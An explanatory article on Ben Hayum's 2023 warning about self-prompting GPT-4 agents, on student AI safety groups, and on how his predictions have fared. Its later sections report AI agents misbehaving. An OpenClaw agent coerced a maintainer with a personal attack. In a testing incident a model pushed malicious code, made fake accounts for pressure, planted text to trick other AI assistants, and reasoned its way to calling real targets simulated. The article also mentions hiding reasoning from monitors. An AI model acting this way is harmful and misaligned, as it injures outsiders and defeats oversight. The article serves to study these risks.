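# Ben Hayum on the risks of self-prompting GPT-4 agents and on student AI safety groups

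## Who is Ben Hayum, and what did he want a student AI safety group to do?

Ben Hayum founded the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative (WAISI), a student group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, while he was an undergraduate there. Most readers know him from one post, *Risks from GPT-4 Byproduct of Recursively Optimizing AIs*, published on two internet forums in spring 2023. In it he warned that hobbyists were building programs that used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to pursue goals with little human direction, and that AI safety researchers were focused on other things.

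The public record of Hayum consists of little more than the post, his replies to commenters and a short interview on Wisconsin public television. No essay by him on running student groups has turned up, nor any account of his later career. His case for a student group therefore comes from a few spoken sentences and a paragraph of acknowledgements. It can still be checked against other organizers' detailed writing on what such groups achieve, and against the experience of WAISI, which has continued under other students.

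### The setting in spring 2023

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. With further training to follow instructions, it can hold a conversation, draft an essay or write computer code. OpenAI released such a model to the public as ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Remzi Arpaci-Dusseau, founding dean of Madison's new computing college, told Schmitt in *The UW's AI Moment* that it felt like technology "dropped on us from the future". GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in March 2023.

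Programmers could use GPT-4 through an API, a paid connection that lets an outside program send text to OpenAI's model and get text back. Customers never get a copy of the model, and OpenAI can cut off their access. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights") for anyone to download and run, and cannot take them back. In spring 2023, no open-weight model was nearly as capable as GPT-4.

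People in AI safety spent much of their effort on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Much of the argument about it took place on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong began in 2009 as a forum about clear reasoning and became a main venue for debate about AI risk. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, many of whom rank AI among the most serious dangers. Hayum published his post, his first on LessWrong, on both sites. He wrote it within three days of coming across the GPT-4 programs on Twitter.

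### How WAISI began and what it was for

The Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative was founded in spring 2023, according to its EA Forum page, around the time GPT-4 was released. Student AI safety groups were still rare. *AI safety university groups*, an early guide, mentions only 16 known groups, compared with more than 80 university groups for effective altruism.

McCauley (2024), in *Professors, students tackle generative AI at UW-Madison*, a report for PBS Wisconsin, names Hayum, by then a senior, as WAISI's founder, but he told her that "a group of us" had decided to get involved because AI was a really big deal. In his post, he thanks Austin Witte and Akhil Polamarasetty, whom he calls fellow organizers, for comments on it, but doesn't say whether they were involved from the start.

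Hayum told McCauley that he wanted a "system" that could help "many students year after year" into an important field, and that would also educate people about the field's problems and raise awareness of them. The emphasis on continuity makes sense on a campus, where students leave after four years. A club can pass on its reading list, contacts and room bookings, so new students interested in AI risk don't have to start over.

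Hayum also found organizing the WAISI community "incredibly fruitful" because members could spar over ideas and see which ones survived. His post was a small test of that claim. His fellow organizers gave him feedback on it, but the biggest criticism he then received was that he might be misleading people about how intelligent and dangerous the GPT-4 programs were, and he added a long clarification at the top. The organizers of the brand-new club had missed a problem that other readers noticed. The hurry probably explains part of this, but a few friends who share a worry are also less likely to notice when one of them overstates it.

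On its own page, WAISI emphasizes careers. The group aspires to be "an incubator for high-impact careers" and offers to teach students about the risks of increasingly capable AI, train them in technical skills, and help them find work on those risks. This fits what Hayum said on television about getting students into the field, but the page is unsigned, so someone else may have written it.

### What he told a television audience

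McCauley's report is mostly about two professors and ChatGPT in the classroom. Yonatan Mintz, an engineer, finds the chatbot useful for making prose sound natural, and Nate Jung has his writing students discuss when to use it. Hayum appears near the end and names misinformation as one danger. Speaking as an imagined manipulator, he describes targeting a person with misinformation they are susceptible to because of their preferences and biases. McCauley mentions that club members also discuss using AI on problems from climate change to global health.

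These dangers are very different from the ones in his post. In the television version, a person uses AI to deceive somebody. In the post, the danger comes from a program that gathers more capability as it pursues a goal, because capability helps with almost any goal. A careless hobbyist could start such a program without intending any harm.

The interview does not show that Hayum had changed his mind. It consists of a few edited clips in a general-interest piece, and Mintz had already brought up HAL 9000 and the Terminator as the sort of "crazy stuff" the words "artificial intelligence" call to mind. Still, a viewer would not have learned that the club's founder had written about AI programs seeking power.

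Organizers of campus groups disagree about how openly to discuss the most extreme risks. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide that seems to date from 2024, collects the opinions of organizers from 13 university groups, at a time when about 70 such groups existed. At a workshop, around 15 organizers voted on a list of claims. They voted 9 to 0.5 in favor of explicitly mentioning catastrophic risk in advertising, but 8 to 3.5 against the claim that outreach should be as truthful as possible, even if it sounds "doomy". The half-votes presumably came from people who were torn.

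So most of these organizers would name the subject on a poster but avoid a gloomy tone. They also accepted wording that ranged from "existential risks" to the much milder "risks from advanced AI". The phrase on WAISI's page, "risks that come with increasingly capable AI", is at the mild end of that range, while Hayum's television clips fall outside it.

The mild approach has some support. In a comment under the guide, a co-founder of the group at the University of Buenos Aires wrote that they played down catastrophic risk at first and let the course materials introduce it gradually. One regular, a physics professor, had come to learn about reducing bias in her research and found that AI safety was a much bigger subject than she expected. But this is one anecdote, and the votes record only opinions, since nobody compared turnout under two kinds of poster. The guide also gives only vote totals,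 which describe organizers in general rather than those at Madison.

### Do student groups bring people into the field?

The most favourable evidence for Hayum's idea appears in *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, a July 2026 appeal for new founders. It cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common career influence. This supports the idea, but the survey covered only people who had ended up in the field. It therefore doesn't show how many students attended a group and chose other careers, or how many respondents would have entered the field anyway.

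Groups that have looked at their own intake are more cautious. The founders of the University of British Columbia club recall in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that they hoped to get one to three students excited. More than 50 people joined their programs in the first academic year, and events averaged over 30 attendees. From limited evidence, the founders judged the effect on careers "significant but not huge".

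Georgia Tech's group has published the most detailed numbers. Its main offering is an introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course that students apply to join. In an earlier retrospective, *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, its organizers estimated that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members, although more than 90% of engaged members and organizers had come in through the course. Khire, yix and colleagues reported a much better year, which they call an outlier, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. The group accepted over 150 people into its introductory courses, had between 50 and 100 active members, and saw more than 15 members go on to paid fellowships or full-time roles in AI safety. That is about one placement for every ten people accepted, though some of those placed may have joined in earlier years.

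They are just as frank about what failed:

- In the technical course, cohorts ended at about half their starting size. Policy cohorts kept about 85%.
- Of some 40 people who joined a demanding self-study program in AI engineering, 2 still work with the group. The organizers have scrapped it.
- Of six research projects that the organizers mentored for course graduates, they expect two to produce something publishable.

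Khire and colleagues report that almost everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or looks likely to stay in AI safety, showed an early interest in the subject. Such a club may mostly be finding students who were already inclined this way and helping them progress faster. Khire and colleagues therefore recommend focusing scarce organizer time on a few highly motivated people. The organizers at the workshop similarly voted 9 to 2 that introductory courses should be selective, for example by accepting fewer than half of applicants. According to *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, the most impactful careers from these groups have often been those of the organizers.

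Hayum spoke of helping "many students", but this evidence suggests that few end up in the field. Admitting many students may still be the way to find those few. Khire and colleagues admit that their selection is noisy and that they lost several great applicants in the autumn because they had too few places. They advise running more introductory courses as long as promising people apply.

The organizers at the workshop voted 9 to 2 for having students do the reading during the session, because many don't do it at home. Georgia Tech is considering going back to this. WAISI was running a technical course by 2025. A conference biography of one of its leaders, UW–Madison's *Sakman, Viktoria*, lists topics such as reward specification (stating correctly what a system should be trained to do), adversarial attacks (inputs built to make a model misbehave) and interpretability (working out what happens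 inside a model).

In his post, Hayum considered whether raising awareness through better public discussion of AI might dissuade people from building dangerous programs. He thought success was far from likely because public opinion is so hard to change. A student club has a more modest task, since it reaches one campus at a time.

### WAISI after its founder

Student clubs often fold when their founders graduate, and the organizers of the 13 groups named succession as a significant challenge. WAISI has found new leaders. Hayum was a senior in January 2024, so he would ordinarily have graduated that year. By May 2025 the director was William Anderson. UW–Madison's conference biography *Anderson, William* describes him as a rising junior, so on the usual timetable he would have arrived in Madison the autumn after the club began. Jeremy Kintana has also served as director, and Anaya Mandal was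 a co-president in early 2026. The club's leadership, at least, has continued "year after year" as Hayum planned.

Later organizers took the club beyond campus. On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety legislation, held an exhibition of AI risks in the Rayburn House Office Building. According to the Center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025), groups from 14 universities took part, and Representative Bill Foster of Illinois and congressional staff tried out the tools. WAISI took part and repeated its demonstrations that May for IT professionals in Madison. UW–Madison's *Present Harms and Future Risks*, the announcement of the May session, describes two of them. One used voice models that imitate emotional speech, which could flood emergency lines with fake calls or persuade a member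 of Congress that invented constituents were angry. The other showed how language-model agents create new weaknesses when a business builds them into its workflows. The second is closer to Hayum's 2023 subject than anything he said on television, but other students presented it, and no evidence links him to the choice.

A year later, WAISI and the university's computing school held a day-long symposium, AI Meets Society. UW–Madison's *AI Meets Society (AIMS) Symposium* lists the date as Saturday, 21 February 2026, and the capacity as 300. Robey's *Researchers, policymakers gather to decode the future of AI* reports that over 150 students, researchers and policymakers attended. The program included speakers from MIT and Brown and a panel with a Republican and a Democrat from the Wisconsin State Assembly. That is considerable reach for a student club, though attendance doesn't show whether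 anyone's view of AI changed.

The same program lists a William L. Anderson, very probably the former director, as a fellow of MATS, a competitive training program for AI safety researchers. Kintana now works at Kairos, an organization that supports student AI safety groups. Both cases fit the observation that a group's main effect is often on its organizers' own careers. The July 2026 appeal for new founders names WAISI as an example of a strong group from outside the most elite universities, but it gives no figures for Madison, and Kintana advises the project behind it. WAISI seems not to have published a tally of placements like Georgia Tech's, so it is hard to say how many students, beyond a couple of former directors, have gone from the club into the field.

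## What did he argue about self-prompting agents in 2023?

Hayum posted his warning in early April 2023, about three weeks after GPT-4 came out. He argued that OpenAI could keep GPT-4 under control and still have no control over what other people built around it. He thought hobbyists' programs could become dangerous even if the model inside them was harmless.

Hayum called these agents "recursively optimizing AIs". Most of the programs that spring were self-prompting, meaning they fed a language model's output back to it as the next input and needed little human direction. His term fits a narrower group of agents that also revise their own code, tools or memory.

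### How the loop works

The two best-known agents of that spring were AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer who goes by Significant Gravitas online, wrote AutoGPT. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, made BabyAGI in about three days and had GPT-4 write the code. Each is a wrapper, a piece of ordinary software that sends text to GPT-4 and acts on what comes back. If a user wants a report on waterproof hiking boots, the loop runs roughly like this:

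1. The user types the goal. The wrapper puts it into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as web search.
2. GPT-4 returns a plan (find review sites, compare prices, write the report) and names the next action in a format that software can read.
3. The wrapper carries out that action through a tool, for instance by running the search.
4. The wrapper stores the result in a file or database. GPT-4 keeps nothing from one call to the next and can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so anything the program will need later has to sit outside the model.
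5. The wrapper builds the next prompt from the goal, the latest result and whatever stored notes look relevant. GPT-4 revises the plan and the loop starts again, until GPT-4 reports that the job is complete or the user stops it.

AutoGPT normally waited for the user's approval before acting. A "continuous mode" removed the wait, and the instructions warned that the program might then run forever or do things the user would not usually authorise.

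Hayum stressed that nothing in this loop changes GPT-4, whose weights stay as OpenAI left them. The program around the model can improve by collecting better notes, using new tools or running on better code. Every plan still comes from the same model with the same blind spots, but anyone who connects the program to a stronger model gets a stronger agent without rewriting the rest.

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a LessWrong post from the same week, Seth Herd (2023) thought the loop added several features of human thinking that a bare language model lacks, including planning, checking its own progress and remembering earlier steps. He expected this to raise the model's effective intelligence greatly, though he admitted that the existing programs were limited and error-prone.

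### Why the loops ran off course

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and the program never recovers from one. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With 20 steps at 95% reliability, that is about 36%. At 99% reliability it is about 82%, but it falls to about 37% over 100 steps. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured on AutoGPT.

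Neither assumption holds in real loops. If a program corrected half its mistakes, its error rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and its chance of success over 20 steps would rise from 36% to about 60%. But a wrong result stored in memory reappears in later prompts and makes further errors more likely.

One commenter under Herd's post had spent a few days with both programs and was surprised by how little they could do. Even when writing blog posts from a list or chapters from an outline, the model drifted off the subject in a way it didn't in ordinary chat. The commenter concluded that chat users constantly correct the model without noticing how much work that is. Another commenter blamed AutoGPT's memory. The program had just begun to paste up to 2,500 tokens (word fragments) of loosely related old text into each prompt, and irrelevant text could overwhelm the original instructions.

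Hayum quoted a similar remark by Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI. Karpathy wrote that GPT models, unlike people, are unaware of their own limitations, including that they can barely do mental arithmetic and that one unlucky output can make them go badly wrong. Hayum thought Karpathy was talking about "his Jarvis", a popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub. That seems to have been a mistake, since researchers at Microsoft created the JARVIS that was on GitHub that spring.

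The same arithmetic applies to a program that tries to improve itself. *Alignment of AutoGPT agents*, another LessWrong post of 2023, borrows an idea from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows only if each carrier infects more than one other person. It proposes a number, T0, that measures how much better a system is after one round of self-improvement. If each round left the system 10% worse, it would have about a third of its ability after ten rounds. If each round made it 10% better, it would have about two and a half times as much. According to the post, agents on the models of the time would probably damage themselves and get worse with each round. The post also counts retraining the model as part of a round, which goes further than anything Hayum described, and it offers no way to measure T0.

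### The argument in six premises

Hayum's argument is scattered through the post. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. The big AI companies at least profess a commitment to safety and have policies meant to uphold it. People who use their models through an API need have neither.
2. A program that pursues a goal will probably come to seek power, because power helps with nearly any goal.
3. So many people can build these programs that some of them will certainly be careless.
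4. The better the underlying model is at strategy, the more powerful the agent, even if the model by itself is benign.
5. Once somebody releases the weights of a model this capable, no company stands between the builder and the model.
6. AI safety researchers concentrate on the most advanced models and ignore what others build on top of them.

If all six hold, a company could align its best model perfectly, guard the weights well and still cause serious harm by selling access to the model. Hayum thought the field was overlooking this risk. He sometimes wrote "open source" when he meant API access, which blurs a distinction that matters to the argument.

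### Did the plugin writer seek power?

One of Hayum's two examples was by a developer named Harris Rothaermel. Its agents called themselves endlessly and went off course. Hayum conceded that this version had failed, but said a working one could in theory write and run influential code very fast and with little oversight.

He found the other example much more alarming. Somebody had set a program to write plugins, the add-ons that give a language model new abilities, and it wrote itself a general-purpose HTTP plugin. HTTP is the standard software uses to request pages and data from the web, so a general plugin lets a program contact almost any site. Hayum saw this as an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps achieve another. He argued that the program's final goal was to write better plugins and that it had increased its own power to get there. He called evidence of such behaviour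 "really, really bad".

This reading rests on the idea that a program with almost any goal will do better with more money, computing power and access, and worse if someone switches it off. A capable enough agent might therefore seek resources and avoid shutdown even if nobody asked it to, and the danger would be similar whether its goal was curing a disease or selling shoes.

But the example is weak evidence for it. The program's job was to write plugins, and a programmer with the same assignment might well write the web plugin first because so many others depend on it. It would be more worrying if a program with an unrelated job gave itself web access, worked around a restriction to get it, or kept it after the job was over. Hayum describes none of these. The example does show that a loop could expand its own capabilities without anyone deciding whether it should, which is a reason for oversight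 even if this was ordinary tool-making.

A reader on LessWrong asked Hayum whether these experiments tended to "self-improve out", by adding abilities, or "self-improve in", by fixing bugs and shortening code. The plugin writer was adding abilities, which is the kind of self-improvement that matters for Hayum's worry. Nobody replied with a count of each kind, which would have helped here.

In another trial from those weeks, someone gave one of the agents the goal of making paperclips, the stock example of a harmless goal that leads a superintelligent machine to consume the world. According to a comment under Herd's post, the agent recognized the danger and switched to researching alignment. The commenter, who couldn't remember where the story came from, warned against taking comfort in it. The model had been trained on years of internet writing about paperclips and had also had safety training,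 so its reaction is weak evidence of how it would handle less famous goals.

Readers of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter and published a separate essay on AutoGPT that April, tested whether a model would misread its instructions. They described an AI assistant that ends cancer by killing all life on Earth and asked whether it had satisfied the request. One reader asked an older GPT model four times and counted two of the answers as technically yes. Another got four answers from GPT-4 and had it reduce them to yes or no, and all four were no. These results are mildly reassuring about misunderstanding, but they don't address Hayum's concern, because an agent could understand a request perfectly and still collect far more access than its user would want.

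### Careful companies and careless builders

Hayum's third premise, that some builders will be careless, hardly needs an argument. If only one builder in a thousand were reckless, the chance of finding at least one among 5,000 would be above 99%. Within days of AutoGPT's release, somebody went beyond carelessness and set up ChaosGPT, a copy with the goal of destroying humanity. It ran a few Google searches, identified an old Soviet hydrogen bomb as the most destructive weapon available and posted a tweet about it.

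A malicious or joking builder appeared almost at once but did no damage, because the agent was so weak. When enough people build agents, someone is certain to try making a harmful one, but causing harm also requires a capable agent.

Hayum was more interested in people who meant well. He discussed the developer Significant Gravitas, who had written about empathizing with artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking). Hayum replied that empathy wouldn't align such a system and that the developer was treating a model too much like a person. He added that he didn't want to "dunk on" anyone and that the remedy was to improve how people form their beliefs. A LessWrong commenter asked him to be kinder and objected that thinking of these models as human-like isn't completely wrong, given how alien they might have been. Hayum agreed that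 it wasn't the worst rule of thumb and softened the wording.

Another reader was the sort of person Hayum was worried about. He had been experimenting with autonomous GPT-4 agents, including self-improving ones, intended to continue, and mentioned it "in case anyone wants to try to convince me to stop". Hayum answered that he couldn't convince him either way and pointed him to the clarification at the top of the post. The reply reflects how unsure Hayum was of the danger.

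The contrast between cautious companies and incautious hobbyists is less convincing. Hayum assumed that the companies could build such agents and probably were. OpenAI was already introducing plugins, and one LessWrong commenter dismissed AutoGPT as a "super-trash version" of them. A commenter under Herd's post worried less about the hobbyists than about DeepMind, OpenAI and Google pursuing the same idea in a more principled way. If that is right, Hayum was focusing on the less capable builders, although they were also the ones with no safety policy.

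### How strong were the agents?

In a clarification he added after early criticism, Hayum said he did not expect these programs to cause an intelligence explosion, in which a machine keeps making itself smarter. He had called them "very weak and early agentic AGI" because they pursued goals and had some general ability from the language model. He didn't think they would suddenly discover things that nobody could piece together from text on the internet. But he still held that nobody could guarantee there was no danger, and that the danger grew with each more advanced model.

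Hayum wrote that it "isn't very clear" how powerful the agents were, and that a clear answer would have significantly changed how urgent his post sounded. He felt "a bit safer" because no one seemed to have found a way to keep the loops from derailing, though he expected that people eventually would.

With these concessions, the argument rests mostly on future models. A reader on the EA Forum understood it as a worry about what people would do with GPT-4's successors, and Hayum confirmed that this was his main point. People disagreed about whether the loop would keep getting stronger as the model did.

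One commenter under Herd's post thought the early failures were informative because even a crude wrapper should have revealed any raw ability GPT-4 had to act in the world. The commenter concluded that a better wrapper was unlikely to turn GPT-4 into anything transformative. Others replied that a few weeks was too short a time to judge and that design made a large difference. One of them had spent a long time getting ChatGPT to run Dungeons & Dragons games. Without a memory system, the game master soon forgot the story. Periodic summaries helped, and a second copy of the model that continually trimmed the record worked more smoothly. That experience supports Hayum because changes to the surrounding program improved the results while the model stayed the same. However, it is one hobbyist's impression of a game, and a player notices at once when the story goes wrong, while the user of an unattended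 agent may not notice its mistakes.

Mowshowitz agreed with Hayum that people would turn every available model into an agent, but he was glad they had started early. He feared an "agent overhang", his term for models growing very capable before someone suddenly turned them into agents. He thought weak agents in 2023 would fail in visible and survivable ways, which would give people time to react. He noted that AutoGPT had so far accomplished essentially nothing.

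His case assumes that no one could have stopped the hobbyists. One reader objected that the only proof people wouldn't refrain was AutoGPT itself, and that the safety community had put up only "lackluster pushback". Early failures also help only if somebody acts on them.

### Agents that reason in plain English

Herd accepted much of Hayum's alarm and wrote that ChaosGPT gave him his first visceral fear of AI. But he also thought the new agents might make part of the alignment problem easier. A user states the agent's goals in English and can include ethical ones. The agent also writes its plans in English, so a person or another program can read them. With most AI systems, researchers have to work out what is going on from millions of numbers. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* makes a similar argument at greater length, explaining how language agents help with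 each of the standard safety worries about deep learning. It also recommends more research into making such agents capable, which is close to the opposite of what Hayum wanted.

This is the most substantial challenge to Hayum's second premise, the one about power-seeking. If an agent writes down that it needs more access before taking it, someone can refuse. Herd acknowledged that choosing the right goal remains hard, that an agent can misinterpret a goal or lose it among its subtasks, and that its behaviour may drift if it keeps learning. Some of his readers doubted that the written reasoning is the model's real reasoning. One argued that the model's computation happens in its internal numbers and that the English text may be a poor guide to it. Another pointed out that a model could write in code to avoid a monitor, but that this would make it considerably less capable, at least for models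 of that generation.

A simpler problem in Hayum's scenario is that somebody has to read the text. A hobbyist who turns on continuous mode and goes to bed won't read it, and Hayum wrote his post because of people like that.

### Cutting off an agent

An agent built on GPT-4 stops working when OpenAI closes the account. A commenter under Herd's post imagined a later AutoGPT that breaks into a supercomputer or tricks staff by email before OpenAI bans it. Such an agent would have to defeat OpenAI before it could do the worst harm, so its first disaster would probably be frightening rather than fatal, and might push governments to act. *Alignment of AutoGPT agents* likewise treats dependence on the API as a kind of containment, and concludes that companies must prevent leaks of their model weights and tightly control access.

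Both arguments support Hayum's fifth premise. The commenter noted that an agent running on an open model has no such stop button and could keep starting new copies of itself unnoticed. But the commenter disagreed with Hayum about how dangerous the API was in the meantime. Hayum thought dangerous programs were getting out through it, while the commenter thought it was the one place where someone could still stop them. Someone replying to the commenter questioned whether anyone could tell that a given attack came from AutoGPT, and OpenAI would have to identify the account responsible before closing it.

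### Was the safety field looking elsewhere?

Hayum wrote that nobody seemed to be talking about this, "from my (perhaps secluded) vantage point". He was right to hedge, since LessWrong carried a post about AutoGPT on 5 April and one about ChaosGPT the next day. Herd's post appeared on 9 April and drew about a hundred comments, and Mowshowitz's essay appeared on 13 April. Within about a week of Hayum's post, self-prompting agents were among the main subjects on the site.

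Several commenters told Herd that the idea wasn't new to alignment researchers either. One said that he and other prominent people had repeatedly pointed out how little code it would take to make a future model dangerous. Another had found it obvious but "never said it out loud to avoid acceleration", meaning to avoid encouraging people to build such agents sooner. Herd had kept quiet about wrappers for the same reason. A newcomer in Madison who relied on published research couldn't have known that some researchers had already thought of the idea and kept quiet about it.

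## Have his predictions about agents come true?

Hayum gave a specific timeframe for only one of his forecasts, that open-weight models would come near GPT-4's level within one to two years. The others are vaguer, with phrases like "very soon" and "all over the place", but enough has happened since April 2023 to judge them. He predicted the technology's capabilities well, but was less accurate about whose agents would cause trouble.

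### Open-weight models at GPT-4's level

This forecast came true. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, fifteen months after Hayum's post. TIME reported that the research group Epoch AI judged that open models had needed about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. According to Matuschak in *LLaMa*, the new model scored 88.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, about two points more than the original GPT-4. It scored 89.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, 22 points more than GPT-4. Even the smallest model in the family, with 8 billion parameters instead of 405 billion, beat GPT-4 on HumanEval.

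OpenAI had improved GPT-4 in the meantime, so a stricter test could require matching the later versions. In December 2024, still inside Hayum's two years, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V3 came within 1.5 points of GPT-4o on a composite of four tests by the chip and AI analysts SemiAnalysis.

The current gap between open and closed models depends on how it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. A third comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones.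 Models can learn the answers to public tests in training, so the longer figure may be more accurate. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

By any of these measures, a hobbyist can now download a model much stronger than the GPT-4 that alarmed Hayum. No company can cut off an agent built on that downloaded model.

### Getting the loop to work

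Hayum expected that people would eventually stop the loops from derailing, and wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if there were no way to do it with GPT-4. He was right that the loops would be fixed, but agents running on GPT-4 never accomplished very much.

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 agents in *WebArena* (2023) on realistic mock websites, with tasks such as finding an order or changing a setting. Their best agent finished 14% of the tasks, and people finished 78%. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, to fix real bugs from GitHub. It solved 1.3% of the problems when they showed it some relevant files and asked once for a fix. When they put it in a loop with commands designed for searching, editing and testing code, it solved 12.5%. The better wrapper helped a great deal, but the agent still failed on most of the problems. Hayum never said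 what would count as functioning. If it means finishing some useful jobs, GPT-4 qualified, but it never became reliable enough to do long jobs unsupervised.

Later models did much better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve for the model's chance of success. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

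*p(t)* = 1 / (1 + (*t/h*)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The "50% time horizon" is *h*, because the chance of success is exactly one half when *t* equals *h*. A user who wants better odds has to settle for shorter tasks. If β were 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would be 80% reliable only on tasks of two hours or less. (That value of β is just for illustration.)

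*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of its time, at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months.

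Most of this gain comes from the models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR ran most of them in the same wrapper, with slight changes for two. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the gains largely to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, which the 2023 loops lacked. Hayum had pictured a fixed model inside a program that kept improving. Wrappers did improve, but the models changed more, learning to do much of what AutoGPT's code was meant to add.

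The early climb away from GPT-4's level looks more impressive on METR's chart than it was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. So raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

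Long tasks with checkable answers are also the most favorable kind for models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of those evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

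Agents have still improved steeply at paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Because the index scores the model and wrapper together, it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

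### Are agents everywhere, and do they misbehave?

Hayum expected weak early agents to be "all over the place very soon". In one sense this was already true when he wrote, since three agent projects topped GitHub's trending list. But those programs did little, and agents were no longer weak by the time they became useful enough for people to give them long tasks.

Hobbyists still build self-prompting agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, is the closest successor to AutoGPT, and it has produced the incident closest to what Hayum had in mind. An OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. According to Anthropic (2026), the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to coerce him into reversing the decision. The agent had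 no reputation to protect and could keep writing such posts indefinitely. This is a single case, and how it bears on Hayum's theory depends partly on what the owner had told the agent to do when someone rejected its work.

The best evidence on harmful conduct by agents comes from a test that went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. In July 2026, AISI ran a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that they ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and that in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting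 incident* (2026) states that nine of those 10 runs were by the company's Claude Mythos 5, which was given 43 runs in total.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to get the data by the permitted routes and then turned to a software project whose developers had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted a malicious change to their code, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and planted text meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer rejected the change, the run timed out, and nobody was harmed. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

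### What the replays found

The model had written in its reasoning that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically compress their history into a summary and continue from it. The investigators took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added evidence that the maintainer and the internet were real, and let the model continue. Another program faked the results of the model's actions, so it could not reach anyone. Separately, the investigators asked the model whether an attack would do harm.

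After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even after sixteen it still attacked in every sample. When the investigators then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The model also rarely stopped by itself in Anthropic's own replays. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that it did so in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that the developers were real.

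Some of Mythos 5's reasoning was plainly bad. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often took this as proof that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues found that clearly invalid arguments of this kind always favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, and they call this "motivated reasoning". This is a problem for the hope Seth Herd raised in 2023 that agents planning in plain English would be easier to supervise, because someone who reads an agent's explanation that its target isn't real may believe it.

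To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, the same team built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them. The figures are the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Maker | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
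| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

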